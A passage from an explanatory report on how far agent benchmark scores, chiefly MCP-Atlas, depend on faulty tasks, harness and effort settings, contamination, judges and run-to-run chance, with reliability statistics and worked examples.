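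Real servers can have such bugs too, and task writers based the claims on what the tools returned. If a tool gave the writer a wrong figure, that figure may have become the "correct" answer. A model that repeats it would then pass, while one that corrects it from another source would fail. Reviewers who compare the claims with the tool output wouldn't catch the error, because the two agree.

### Can developers find the faulty tasks?

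At 11 minutes per task, expert review of one model's answers to all 1,000 MCP-Atlas tasks would take about 180 hours, and a new model could expose different faults. *AgentSuite*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces an automated alternative called COBA (component-based benchmark auditing). COBA uses fixed rules and a review by language models to look for mismatches between four connected parts of a task: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. Its findings closely matched those of expert reviewers on widely used benchmarks, and the faulty tasks it found could change how models compared.

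The MCP-Atlas task about advertising has this kind of mismatch, because its rubric requires details that the user didn't ask for. An automated audit could search all 1,000 tasks for claims that the request doesn't call for, and people could then review only the flagged tasks. But the language models doing the search might miss the same problems as the judge, so people would still need to read a random sample of the unflagged tasks.

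Repairing a benchmark can change scores a lot while barely changing the order of the models. Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* reports an audit that found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line work. After the team fixed them, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.958. If errors in MCP-Atlas have a similar effect, a reader can put more trust in a large gap between two models than in the statement that either model completes 80% of the tasks.

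## How far do the test setup and prior exposure move the score?

In December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 Pro had almost the same pass rate on MCP-Atlas, 43.8% and 43.6%. In April 2026, Sonnet was 15 points ahead. Scale had changed the test in the meantime, and the new version suited some models much better than others.

Scale AI announced that it had upgraded the judge and added retries for temporary tool errors. It also replaced a limit of 20 turns per task with a budget of 100 tool calls, however many calls a model makes per turn. Under the old limit, a model that made four calls per turn could make 80 calls, while one that made a single call per turn could make only 20.

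Eight models have scores from before and after. The December figures come from Bandi and colleagues' leaderboard at the time. The last column gives the later run's reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it acts or answers.

| Model | December 2025 | April 2026 | Change | Reasoning effort, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 70.3% | +16.2 points | High |
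| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 59.5% | +15.7 points | High |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 69.8% | +7.5 points | High |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.6% | 67.6% | +7.0 points | Extra high |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.5% | 50.1% | +5.6 points | High |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.6% | 40.2% | +5.6 points | Default |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 62.0% | +4.6 points | High |
| o3 Pro | 43.6% | 44.5% | +0.9 points | Default |

The average gain was 7.9 points. If every model had gained exactly that much, the differences between models would not have changed.

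The actual gains ranged from 0.9 to 16.2 points, so the gaps between models changed too. Gemini 3 Pro went from 8.2 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.5 ahead, and from 3.3 points behind Gemini 3 Flash, the lighter model in the same family, to 8.3 ahead. Chance can't account for this, because with 1,000 tasks it would rarely move a model's score by more than about four points between two runs. The old setup, the new one or both affected the models differently.

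### What caused the changes?

Nobody can tell from the published scores how much the test setup and prior exposure matter, because several things changed at once. The judge is probably not the main reason for the uneven gains, since swapping one newer judge for another shifted most models' scores by similar amounts. However, Scale didn't include the old judge in that comparison.

According to Bandi and colleagues, the harness now allows up to five retries per task and gives the model a summary of the errors. Retries would most help the models that had run into more server errors or had given up after one. The error summary may matter as much as the retries. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of 66 pairings of models and harnesses on command-line and professional tasks, found that models start almost all repairs themselves. The outcome often depended on whether the harness reported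 a failure in a form the model could use.

The reasoning settings may also have changed. The December leaderboard listed the models as running in their "default configuration", but it labelled o3 Pro "high". In the May 2026 paper, o3 Pro is at its default setting and Sonnet 4.5 is at high effort. If Scale turned Sonnet's effort up and o3 Pro's down, that could explain much of the 15-point gap that opened between them. A change in effort can't easily explain why the two Gemini models, which both ran at high effort in 2026, gained very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at default settings in 2026 and gained 5.6 points. If it had the same settings in December, the other changes raised its score by that much.

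Scale could separate some of these causes without rerunning the models. If the new judge marked the December answers, any difference in scores would be due to the judge alone. The other causes need reruns. Testing two settings each for retries, the call budget and reasoning effort, in every combination, would take eight runs per model (2 × 2 × 2). *Harness-Bench* (2026) used a crossed design of this kind, with ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks. It subtracts each model's average and each harness's average from the results to show which models a harness particularly suits.

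### Effort and interfaces

The current leaderboard still mixes effort settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.8% at maximum effort, seven points more than Opus 4.5, which ran at high effort with a reasoning budget of 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Opus 4.6 may be better at using tools, or it may have scored higher only because it could reason for longer. Bandi and colleagues list Haiku 4.5, o3 Pro, the GLM models and Kimi K2.5 at default settings, so the leaderboard doesn't follow the defensible rule of running every model at its highest setting to show the best it can do.

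Evaluators can't always control effort. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in its description of Terminal-Bench that some agent products set or adjust it themselves during a task.

The MCP-Atlas client is the same for all models, but it reaches each one through the provider's own tool-calling interface, and these interfaces also differ. They affect how the model sees the tool descriptions, whether it can make several calls at once and what happens to a badly formed call. Native interfaces are the better choice for a test of tool use. Having every model write its calls in one common text format would look fairer, but it would penalize models that had learned another format in training, and few users would work that way. With native interfaces, however, a bug in a provider's software can look like a weakness in its model. This risk also applies to the open models, which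 Scale runs through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

### When live servers change

MCP-Atlas uses real servers, and Scale can keep only some of them constant. It can fix the versions of the server software and the data in its own databases and files, but not the contents of the web or a mapping company's service. A model tested in October may therefore face a slightly different test from one tested in April, even if Scale has changed nothing.

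The release notes for Terminal-Bench 2.1 (2026) list nine of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 as having outside dependencies that changed after the benchmark was built, even though the tasks run in packaged environments that were supposed to be reproducible. MCP-Atlas depends far more on outside services, but how much changes to those services affect its results is unknown.

There are two fairly cheap ways to measure drift. One is to rerun an old model every few months with identical settings. If Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 69.8% to 64%, the likely cause would be a change in the servers, and newer models' scores would be too low by a similar amount. The other way, which needs no model, is to have a program repeat the calls in each task's reference trajectory and flag the tasks where the servers no longer return the expected outputs recorded there.

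### Memory limits and time limits

Computing resources can affect the score even when the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that varied only these resources, across six configurations. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. In the strictest configuration, the system killed a task's container (the isolated environment in which the model works) as soon as it exceeded that amount. The most generous configuration had no cap, and its success rate was 6 percentage points higher than the strictest one's.

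Between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors such as crashes fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly moved because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the resources and no cap, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while success rose by almost 4 because the model could now solve tasks in ways that were impossible before, such as installing large software packages. For example, when a task asks for a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, some AI models start by installing standard data science tools and run out of memory under a tight limit, while others succeed by writing the mathematics themselves.

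The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. It is probably small on MCP-Atlas too, since looking up facts takes little memory. But MCP-Atlas has other constraints, such as the number of calls, time and server rate limits. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. That seems sensible here too, since the April changes moved some gaps by five times that amount.

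### Do other harnesses change the ranking?

The evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that switching an OpenAI model from OpenAI's harness to a generic one lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

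The choice of harness can change one model's score much more than it changes the average. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 banking cases with each of five harnesses and checked whether they followed rules of conduct. Average compliance across the models ranged from 87.3% to 92.1%, depending on the harness. But Qwen3.8 Flash Next was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer step checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about equally compliant with all five harnesses. With so few cases, the evidence that the harness effect differs between models is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

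By contrast, Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models with three harnesses on 50 coding tasks and found that a given model's pass rates differed by no more than 8 points between harnesses. Nearly all the differences could have been chance, though 50 tasks are too few to rule out a difference of five points. The harness did change the amount of text processed per solved task, by a factor of up to 40. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks with three harness settings and ranked them in the same order each time.

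Differences between harnesses are large on some benchmarks and negligible on others, so rankings can still be meaningful without the harness, but each benchmark needs its own check. The closest thing to such a check for MCP-Atlas is the April re-scoring, in which the order of the leading models changed.

The problem gets worse when developers run the benchmark themselves. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard*, a page from a company that offers access to language models, collects scores from several developers. In Z.ai's table, its own GLM-5.2 scored 77.0%, 0.8 points behind Claude Opus 4.8. On Scale's leaderboard, GLM-5.2 has 77.8% and Opus 4.8, at maximum effort, has 82.2%. The two sources differ by less than one point on GLM-5.2 but by more than four on Opus 4.8. Different effort settings could explain this without bad faith. A developer knows how to get the best out of its own model and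 has little reason to work as hard on a rival's.

Developers may also leave tasks out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score about 67% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

### Is the setup part of the ability?

People who use AI products always use a model through a harness. If Claude Code makes a model better at fixing software, a company that buys Claude Code gets that benefit, so for that company the harness doesn't contaminate the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that people read the same score in three incompatible ways: as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a property of the agent they might deploy.

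Whether a setup effect is irrelevant variance depends on the claim being made. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models with several harnesses if the claim is about the models. If the claim is about a deployed system, the harness is part of what the test measures. MCP-Atlas ranks models by name, so its claim is about the models, but it tests them all with one harness, a generic client. A firm that plans to use a model in a different product has to assume that the result carries over.

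Server outages are irrelevant on either reading, and Scale was right to add retries. But recovering from errors is part of tool use, and a harness that handles too many errors itself tests less of that skill.

Limits on calls, time and memory are harder to classify. Buchanan and colleagues found that the 29.9-point gap between harnesses closed when each task had a larger budget, so the slower pairing could do the work but not in time. That is a real failure when a customer is waiting on the phone, but not when a report is due tomorrow. Anthropic's experiment suggests that if a benchmark isn't meant to test efficiency, its developers should raise the limit until it stops causing accidental failures, but not so far that it opens up new ways of solving the tasks. The developers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method for version 4.0 and gave every task eight hours, a limit that leading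 models rarely reach. Scale believes that 100 calls are enough for MCP-Atlas, which could be tested by running a few models with limits of 50, 100 and 200 calls.

Terminal-Bench also has a version numbering system that would have helped in April. A change to the tasks, tools or resources raises the first number, and old results need a rerun. A change to the grading raises the second number, and old answers only need regrading. Under these rules, the new call budget would have required a rerun and the new judge a regrade. Scale did re-score every model on its leaderboard, but 62.3% and 69.8% both still circulate as Claude Opus 4.5's score on "MCP-Atlas".

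### Public and private tasks

Prior exposure to the tasks can inflate a model's score whatever the test setup. Scale keeps half of the tasks private partly to detect this. A model trained on the 500 public tasks should do better on those than on the private ones.

Most models do. The leaderboard gives Scale AI's pass rates for all 1,000 tasks and for the public half, and since the halves are equal in size, the private rate is twice the overall rate minus the public rate. GPT-5.5 passed 75.3% overall and 79.4% of the public tasks, so it passed 71.2% of the private ones, a gap of 8.2 points. These are the gaps for the 20 models that Scale re-scored:

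| Developer | Models | Average gap (public minus private) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 8.4 points | 7.0 to 9.6 |
| Google | 4 | 5.2 points | 4.0 to 6.6 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 4.8 points | 2.0 to 7.2 |
| Open models (GLM and Kimi) | 3 | 3.8 points | −0.8 to 6.2 |
| Meta | 1 | 0.4 points | – |

A gap between two pass rates for a single model means little by itself. If a model passes 75% of tasks, the standard error of its pass rate on 500 tasks is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.9 points. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is √2 times as large, or 2.7 points, so chance alone gives a 95% range of about ±5.4 points.

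Nineteen of the 20 models did better on the public half, but this isn't evidence of exposure, because all the models took the same tasks. If the public half contains more of the easy tasks, every model will tend to do better on it, and averaging over 20 models won't remove the effect. An easier public half is the most natural explanation for the overall average gap of 5.6 points.

Easier public tasks wouldn't explain why the gap between public and private scores is 3.6 points larger for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's. This difference also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, which are the only ones outsiders can run, by 79.4% to 79.0%, but behind on the private tasks, by 71.2% to 74.6%.

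Chance might still explain the 3.6-point difference. Models from one developer tend to share strengths, so six of them aren't six independent pieces of evidence. The likely size of a chance difference depends on how much the gap between the developers varies across tasks, where the gap is the share of OpenAI's six models that passed a task minus the share of Anthropic's six. If the gap has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 95% of random splits into halves would produce differences within ±3.7 points, and 3.6 would be unremarkable. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the range shrinks to ±2.5 and chance becomes a poor explanation. Scale has the results for each task, so it could split the 1,000 tasks at random thousands of times and count how often a difference this large occurs.

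Bandi and colleagues caution against attributing the gaps to contamination (test material in the models' training data), and the pattern of gaps supports their caution. The version of o3 Pro that Scale listed in December dates from June 2025, three months before Scale introduced the benchmark, yet its gap is 8.6 points, about the same as for OpenAI's later models. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.5 has a larger gap (7.2 points) than the newer Opus 4.6 (4.4) and Opus 4.7 (3.4), although the newer models had more opportunity to train on the public tasks. The public half may just contain more of the kinds of task that OpenAI's models are good at.

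A small gap between the public and private scores doesn't rule out prior exposure either, because a model that had trained on both halves would have no particular advantage on the public one. The private half isn't completely secret, because Scale has to send its prompts, though not its claims, to the developer's servers to test a closed model.

Models can also be exposed to answers during the test itself. The public tasks and their answers are online, and many tasks give the model a search engine, so even an old model could come across the answers. Something similar happens in coding benchmarks, where the fix for a bug may be in the project's later history or on the web. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, hid the history, blocked most network access and compared the results with those from its standard harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the difference was under 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6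 but 9.1 points for the newer Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. Such leaks can therefore raise some models' scores much more than others'.

For MCP-Atlas, Scale could check the harness's logs to see whether any model opened a page with the published answers. It could also compare the public-private gap on tasks that offer web tools with the gap on tasks that don't. Scale can't cut off web access as Cursor did, because web search is part of what the benchmark tests, but it could block the dataset's own pages and known copies.

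## How much of a score or a ranking is luck?

Scale AI ran each model once on each of the 1,000 MCP-Atlas tasks. A second run with the same settings would give a slightly different pass rate by chance, because language models pick their words partly at random and live servers sometimes fail. A new set of 1,000 tasks would also change the pass rate, because every model does better or worse on some tasks than its general ability would suggest.

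Suppose a steady model always solves the same 75% of tasks and always fails the rest, while an erratic model has a 75% chance of solving each task on every run. Both would score about 75% on a single run, and nobody could distinguish them by those results. On a second run of the same tasks, the steady model would get exactly the same score, while the erratic model would fail some tasks it had passed and pass some it had failed.

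### Lessons from practical exams

In the early 1990s, several American states were trying performance assessments, in which pupils carry out a practical task and a trained rater marks the work. Many people worried that the raters would disagree. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) measured how much a score depended on the rater, the task, the occasion and the method of testing.

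In one study, 186 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils did three science tasks. They worked out which of three paper towels soaked up the most water, used batteries, bulbs and wires to identify the contents of six sealed boxes, and tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places, and light or dark ones. Each task was worth up to six points. Twenty-six pupils did the tasks on two occasions, and two raters marked the notebooks that 48 pupils kept for two of the tasks.

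Shavelson and colleagues also analysed results from 105 pupils doing mathematics tasks, 120 pupils taking a Californian science test with five practical stations, and 176 members of the US Marine Corps and Navy doing hands-on tests of their jobs. The pattern was much the same in all three groups. Trained raters marked consistently, so the choice of rater hardly mattered, but the choice of task mattered a lot, because a pupil who did well with the sealed boxes might do badly with the sow bugs. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that a reliable score requires a large number of tasks.

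In 1997, Cronbach and three other measurement experts pointed out a gap in this argument. Pupils usually do each task only once, so if a girl does badly on the sow bugs, testers can't tell whether she is weak at that kind of task or just did badly that time. Testers can reduce the effect of a stable weakness by including a fixed share of each kind of task, but this doesn't help with temporary lapses. The researchers re-analysed their data in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* and confirmed that what had looked like an effect of the task was partly an effect of the task on that particular occasion.

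MCP-Atlas has the same gap. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Bandi and colleagues report 20,000 runs for 20 models, which is one run per model per task, so we can't tell from their data how much of a model's unevenness across tasks would recur if the runs were repeated.

### Splitting a score into its sources

Shavelson and colleagues used generalizability theory, a statistical method that Cronbach and others set out in a 1972 book. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a short introduction. The analyst first decides which conditions of the test, such as the tasks, the harness, the judge or the wording of a prompt, could be replaced with equally acceptable ones. The analyst then uses a first study to estimate how much each condition contributes to the differences between scores, and from those estimates predicts how reliable a test would be with more tasks, judges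 or harnesses.

For a ranking of models, the calculation starts from a model's average result over several tasks and harnesses. That average reflects the model's general ability plus several deviations:

- **Task difficulty and harness quality.** If all the models face the same tasks in the same harnesses, these raise or lower every score equally, so they don't affect the ranking.
- **Model-by-task interaction.** A model does better or worse on a particular task than its ability and the task's difficulty predict.
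- **Model-by-harness interaction.** A harness suits one model better than another.
- **Residual.** This is everything specific to one model on one task in one harness, including how that run happened to go.

Averaging n independent deviations divides their variance by n. The model-by-task variance is therefore divided by the number of tasks, the model-by-harness variance by the number of harnesses, and the residual variance by the number of task-harness combinations. Reliability is the variance due to real differences between models as a share of the total:

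- reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task) / tasks + V(model × harness) / harnesses + V(residual) / (tasks × harnesses)]

The result lies between 0 and 1. Its square root is the correlation between the observed averages and the averages the models would get over all acceptable tasks and harnesses.

Suppose the four variances are 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 3.29. The first three are invented, and the last is π²/3, the residual variance in the standard statistical model for pass-or-fail results. With 50 tasks and one harness, reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.03 + 0.5 + 0.066), or 0.63. The table gives the reliability of other designs and the chance that a test ranks two randomly chosen models in the right order, assuming that abilities and errors are normally distributed.

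| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.66 | 80% |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 | 80% |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.74 | 83% |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.85 | 88% |

Going from 50 tasks to 1,000 adds only 0.03, because the model-by-harness variance of 0.5 does not change with the number of tasks. Ten tasks in each of four harnesses give a better ranking than 1,000 tasks in one, with 4% of the runs.

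This assumes the claim is about the models in general. If it is only about how they perform in this one harness, the 0.5 counts as a real difference between models instead of error, and reliability becomes 1.5 / (1.5 + 4.79 / tasks). That is 0.94 with 50 tasks and more than 0.99 with 1,000. Results that are almost perfectly reliable for this narrower claim can have mediocre reliability for the general one.

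Claims about a model's score are harder to support than claims about its rank. If the writers happen to produce an easy set of tasks, every model's score rises and the ranking stays the same. But a firm that requires a pass rate of at least 80% would accept models it should have rejected.

### What 30,000 runs showed

Hardy and colleagues applied this method to real leaderboards in October 2026, in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks, nine from Princeton's HAL leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks taken from many benchmarks. Their reliability figures for single benchmarks come only from the nine HAL ones, which together have 54 models, 13 harnesses and 1,117 tasks. (They count the same model at two effort settings as two models.)

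They asked how reliably each benchmark ranks complete systems, meaning a model in a particular harness, and how reliably it ranks the models themselves. Here are six of the nine:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
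| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all nine benchmarks, reliability ranges from 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models. By the same normal-curve calculation as before, a benchmark with a reliability of 0.15 ranks two random models correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a reliability of 0.84, this rises to 87%.

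The number of tasks is a poor guide to how well a benchmark ranks models. CORE-Bench Hard ranks them most reliably with 45 tasks, and Online-Mind2Web least reliably with 300. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise any of the nine reliabilities by at most 0.10, with the largest gain for τ-bench's airline tasks. Hardy and colleagues also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the rankings from two randomly chosen harnesses would agree on the same tasks. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web.

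These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web's 0.15, for example, runs from nearly 0 to 0.58. HAL also usually pairs a general-purpose harness with one built for the benchmark, and these may disagree more than two ordinary harnesses would. Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If they are all about equally good, reliability is low even for a well-designed benchmark, because there is little real difference to detect.

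Hardy and colleagues propose spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks, so that no single benchmark's peculiarities decide the ranking. They project that this would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. The full HAL evaluation cost more than $47,000, while 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost about $8,100 and give a reliability of about 0.71. When they repeatedly drew 15 random tasks per benchmark and ranked the models again, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full one, although the same model came first only 83% of the time.

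Even a pooled ranking can mislead if it uses plain averages, because a model's average also reflects the harness it ran in. Hardy and colleagues' statistical estimates, which adjust for the harness, matched the rankings on four outside benchmarks better than plain averages did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. But three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, and the improvement on each benchmark alone could have been due to chance.

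Pooling also changes what the ranking measures. The nine HAL benchmarks include competitive programming and scientific research, so the pooled ranking reflects how well models do at agentic work in general. A more reliable ranking of tool use would need to pool several tool-use benchmarks.

MCP-Atlas isn't one of the 22 benchmarks, and it has only one harness, so its results can't show how much the ranking would change in another. The uneven gains after the April 2026 re-scoring suggest that the test setup matters, but several things changed at once. Running eight models on 100 tasks in three MCP clients would be more informative and would take only 2,400 runs, about an eighth of the number used for the May 2026 results. This wouldn't give a precise estimate, but it would probably show whether MCP-Atlas is more like CORE-Bench Hard or Online-Mind2Web.

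### What the margin of error covers

MCP-Atlas pass rates come with a margin of error, such as 78.2% ± 2.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Bandi and colleagues calculate it by bootstrapping. They draw 1,000 results at random from the model's 1,000 results, allowing repeats, and work out the pass rate. They do this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the pass rates form the interval. The textbook formula, 1.96 × √(0.782 × 0.218 / 1,000), gives almost the same margin, 2.6 points.

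The interval describes how much the score might change with 1,000 other tasks of the same kind, each run once. It therefore covers both luck in the choice of tasks and ordinary luck in the run, but can't separate them. The steady and erratic models would both get 75% ± 2.7, even though all of the steady model's uncertainty comes from which tasks the writers chose and all of the erratic model's comes from how the run went.

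The distinction affects how best to spend an evaluation budget. A third hypothetical model always solves 60% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on the other 30%. It also averages 75%, with a margin of ±2.7 points on a single run of 1,000 tasks. Running every task four times would narrow the margin to ±2.2 points. Running 4,000 different tasks once each would take about as much computing and narrow it to ±1.3 points. But new tasks require a lot of expert work, an average of 4.6 hours each for MCP-Atlas.

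The interval doesn't account for anything that affects many tasks at once. A different judge moves a model's score by 2 to 5 points, and a different harness or effort setting can move it further. An hour-long outage might spoil dozens of tasks in one model's run and none in another's. The bootstrap also keeps the same 36 servers throughout, so the interval captures little of how a model's score would change with 36 others. Resampling whole servers along with their tasks would give some idea of that change and would probably widen the interval.

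### Comparing two models

Scale treats models as tied when their margins of error overlap, which is stricter than necessary. Under this rule, Muse Spark 1.1 (88.1% ± 1.95) and GLM 5.3 (84.2% ± 2.15) shared first place in October 2026. But two independent scores are unlikely to be off by the full margin in opposite directions. The margin for the gap between them is √(1.95² + 2.15²), or 2.9 points, and the actual gap is 3.9, so luck with tasks and runs probably doesn't explain Muse Spark's lead. The strict rule does provide some protection against sources of error that the margins leave out.

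A better method is to compare the models task by task. All models take the same tasks, so a hard set lowers both scores and has much less effect on the gap. Only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails help show which is better. If the first model alone passes b of the n tasks and the second alone passes c, the gap is (b − c) / n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

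In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.1% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 76.8%, a gap of 2.3 points. The published totals don't show how often the two models had different results on the same task, but that number decides whether the gap could be chance:

| Tasks that only one of the two passed | Passed only by Opus 4.7 | Passed only by Opus 4.6 | Gap with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 62 | 39 | 2.3 ± 2.0 |
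| 201 | 112 | 89 | 2.3 ± 2.8 |
| About 344 (if their results were unrelated) | About 183 | About 161 | 2.3 ± 3.6 |

Two versions of the same model probably succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so the last row is the least likely to apply to them. Scale has the results for each task, so it could publish which row applies to each pair of models.

The choice of judge still affects a task-by-task comparison. Opus 4.7 was 2.3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 with Gemini as the judge and 1.8 points ahead with GPT-5.4, but 0.3 points behind with Claude.

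The choice of judge has very little effect on the ranking of all 20 models. In a small generalizability study of the published pass rates under the three judges, the variance between models is 132 squared percentage points and the model-by-judge variance is 0.55. The reliability of a ranking by one judge is therefore 132 / 132.55, or 0.996. Among the top six models, which are much closer together, the variances are 6.0 and 0.59, and reliability falls to 0.91. The published rates also give a rough lower limit on the ranking's reliability with new tasks and runs.

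| What might have been different | Reliability for all 20 models | Reliability for the top six |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.996 | 0.91 |
| The tasks and the run | At least 0.98 | At least 0.74 |
| The harness | Unknown | Unknown |

As with the pupils in 1993, the choice of tasks and random variation between runs seem to matter more than the choice of judge. MCP-Atlas can easily separate strong models from weak ones, but its ranking of the top models is less reliable.

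Agreement between repeated judgements can also overstate how reliable a score is. Kishore used simulated scores for 120 requests written by learners of English, in which three language models each marked every request five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. Repeated marks from the same model and wording agreed almost perfectly (0.91 to 0.94), but the reliability of a single mark was only 0.74 when other models and wordings counted as equally acceptable. Marking five times with the same model and wording raised this to 0.78, while four marks spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

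Kishore had also built in a flaw that made all three models give extra marks for length. The analysis counted this shared bias as a real difference between the requests, which made the scores look more reliable. If all the MCP-Atlas judges scored long answers too high, the 0.996 wouldn't show it.

### Passing every time

A user who asks for the same report every Monday cares about more than a model's average. The developers of τ-bench introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on all of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs. For the three imaginary models, which all have a pass rate of 75%, the results are very different:

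| Model | All four runs succeed (pass^4) | At least one of four succeeds (pass@4) | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always solves the same 75% of tasks | 75% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Mixed: always solves 60%, never solves 10%, even chance on the rest | 62% | 88% | 0.70 |
| Erratic: 75% chance on every task | 32% | 99.6% | 0.25 |

The erratic model's pass^4 is 0.75⁴, or 32%. It would fail the Monday user unpredictably, about one week in four. The steady model would either always produce the report or never produce it, and the user would know which after one attempt. But the erratic model is better for someone who can recognize a good answer and try again, since it almost always succeeds within four attempts.

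The last column shows outcome consistency, a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and the overall figure is the average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that always fails every task therefore gets a perfect score, so the figure is only meaningful alongside the pass rate.

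A model can also look consistent by chance when evaluators run each task only a few times. With five runs per task, the erratic model's outcome consistency would average 0.40 instead of its true 0.25. Comparisons of outcome consistency are fair only between models with the same number of runs per task.

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" for a property of the agent, not of the measurement. An unreliable agent can have a reliable score, since the erratic model would get about 75% on every run of 1,000 tasks. They borrow their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and break it into four parts with twelve measures in total:

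- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs have similar results, take similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- **Robustness** is how well success holds up when tools fail, data arrives in a different format or someone rewords the request.
- **Predictability** is whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Safety** is how often the model breaks rules, such as one against deleting data, and how much harm results.

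One study tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy had risen much more. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety, which is reported separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The finding is a useful warning against reading a rising pass rate as growing dependability, but the size of the lag depends on which measures are averaged. For example, a third of the consistency score measures whether the model takes the same steps each time. That matters to an auditor who has to check how the work was done, but a user with a factual question has no reason to mind if the model searches Wikipedia one time and a museum catalogue the next, as long as both answers are right. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some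 evaluators may want to leave this part out.

MCP-Atlas results can't show a model's pass^k or outcome consistency, because both need repeated runs. The repeated LiveMCPBench evaluations are no substitute, because the marking criteria changed between runs.

Scale could measure how much results vary between runs without repeating every task. Running each model five times on a random sample of 200 tasks would double the number of runs and show which failures recur. The judge should also grade some answers more than once. If a model always gave a good answer but the judge passed it only 95% of the time, the model's pass^4 would be 81%, and the judge's inconsistency would be counted as the model's.

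Repeating an identical task doesn't show whether a success depends on the task's small details. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to test this. In this benchmark, models configure simulated computer networks in 480 versions of 96 task templates. Versions of a template have the same goal but can differ in details such as network addresses and device settings. If a model solves one version and fails another, the cause could be the details or chance variation between runs, so evaluators would need to repeat some versions to tell which. They would also have to calculate margins of error from the 96 templates, because five versions of one template are not independent tests.

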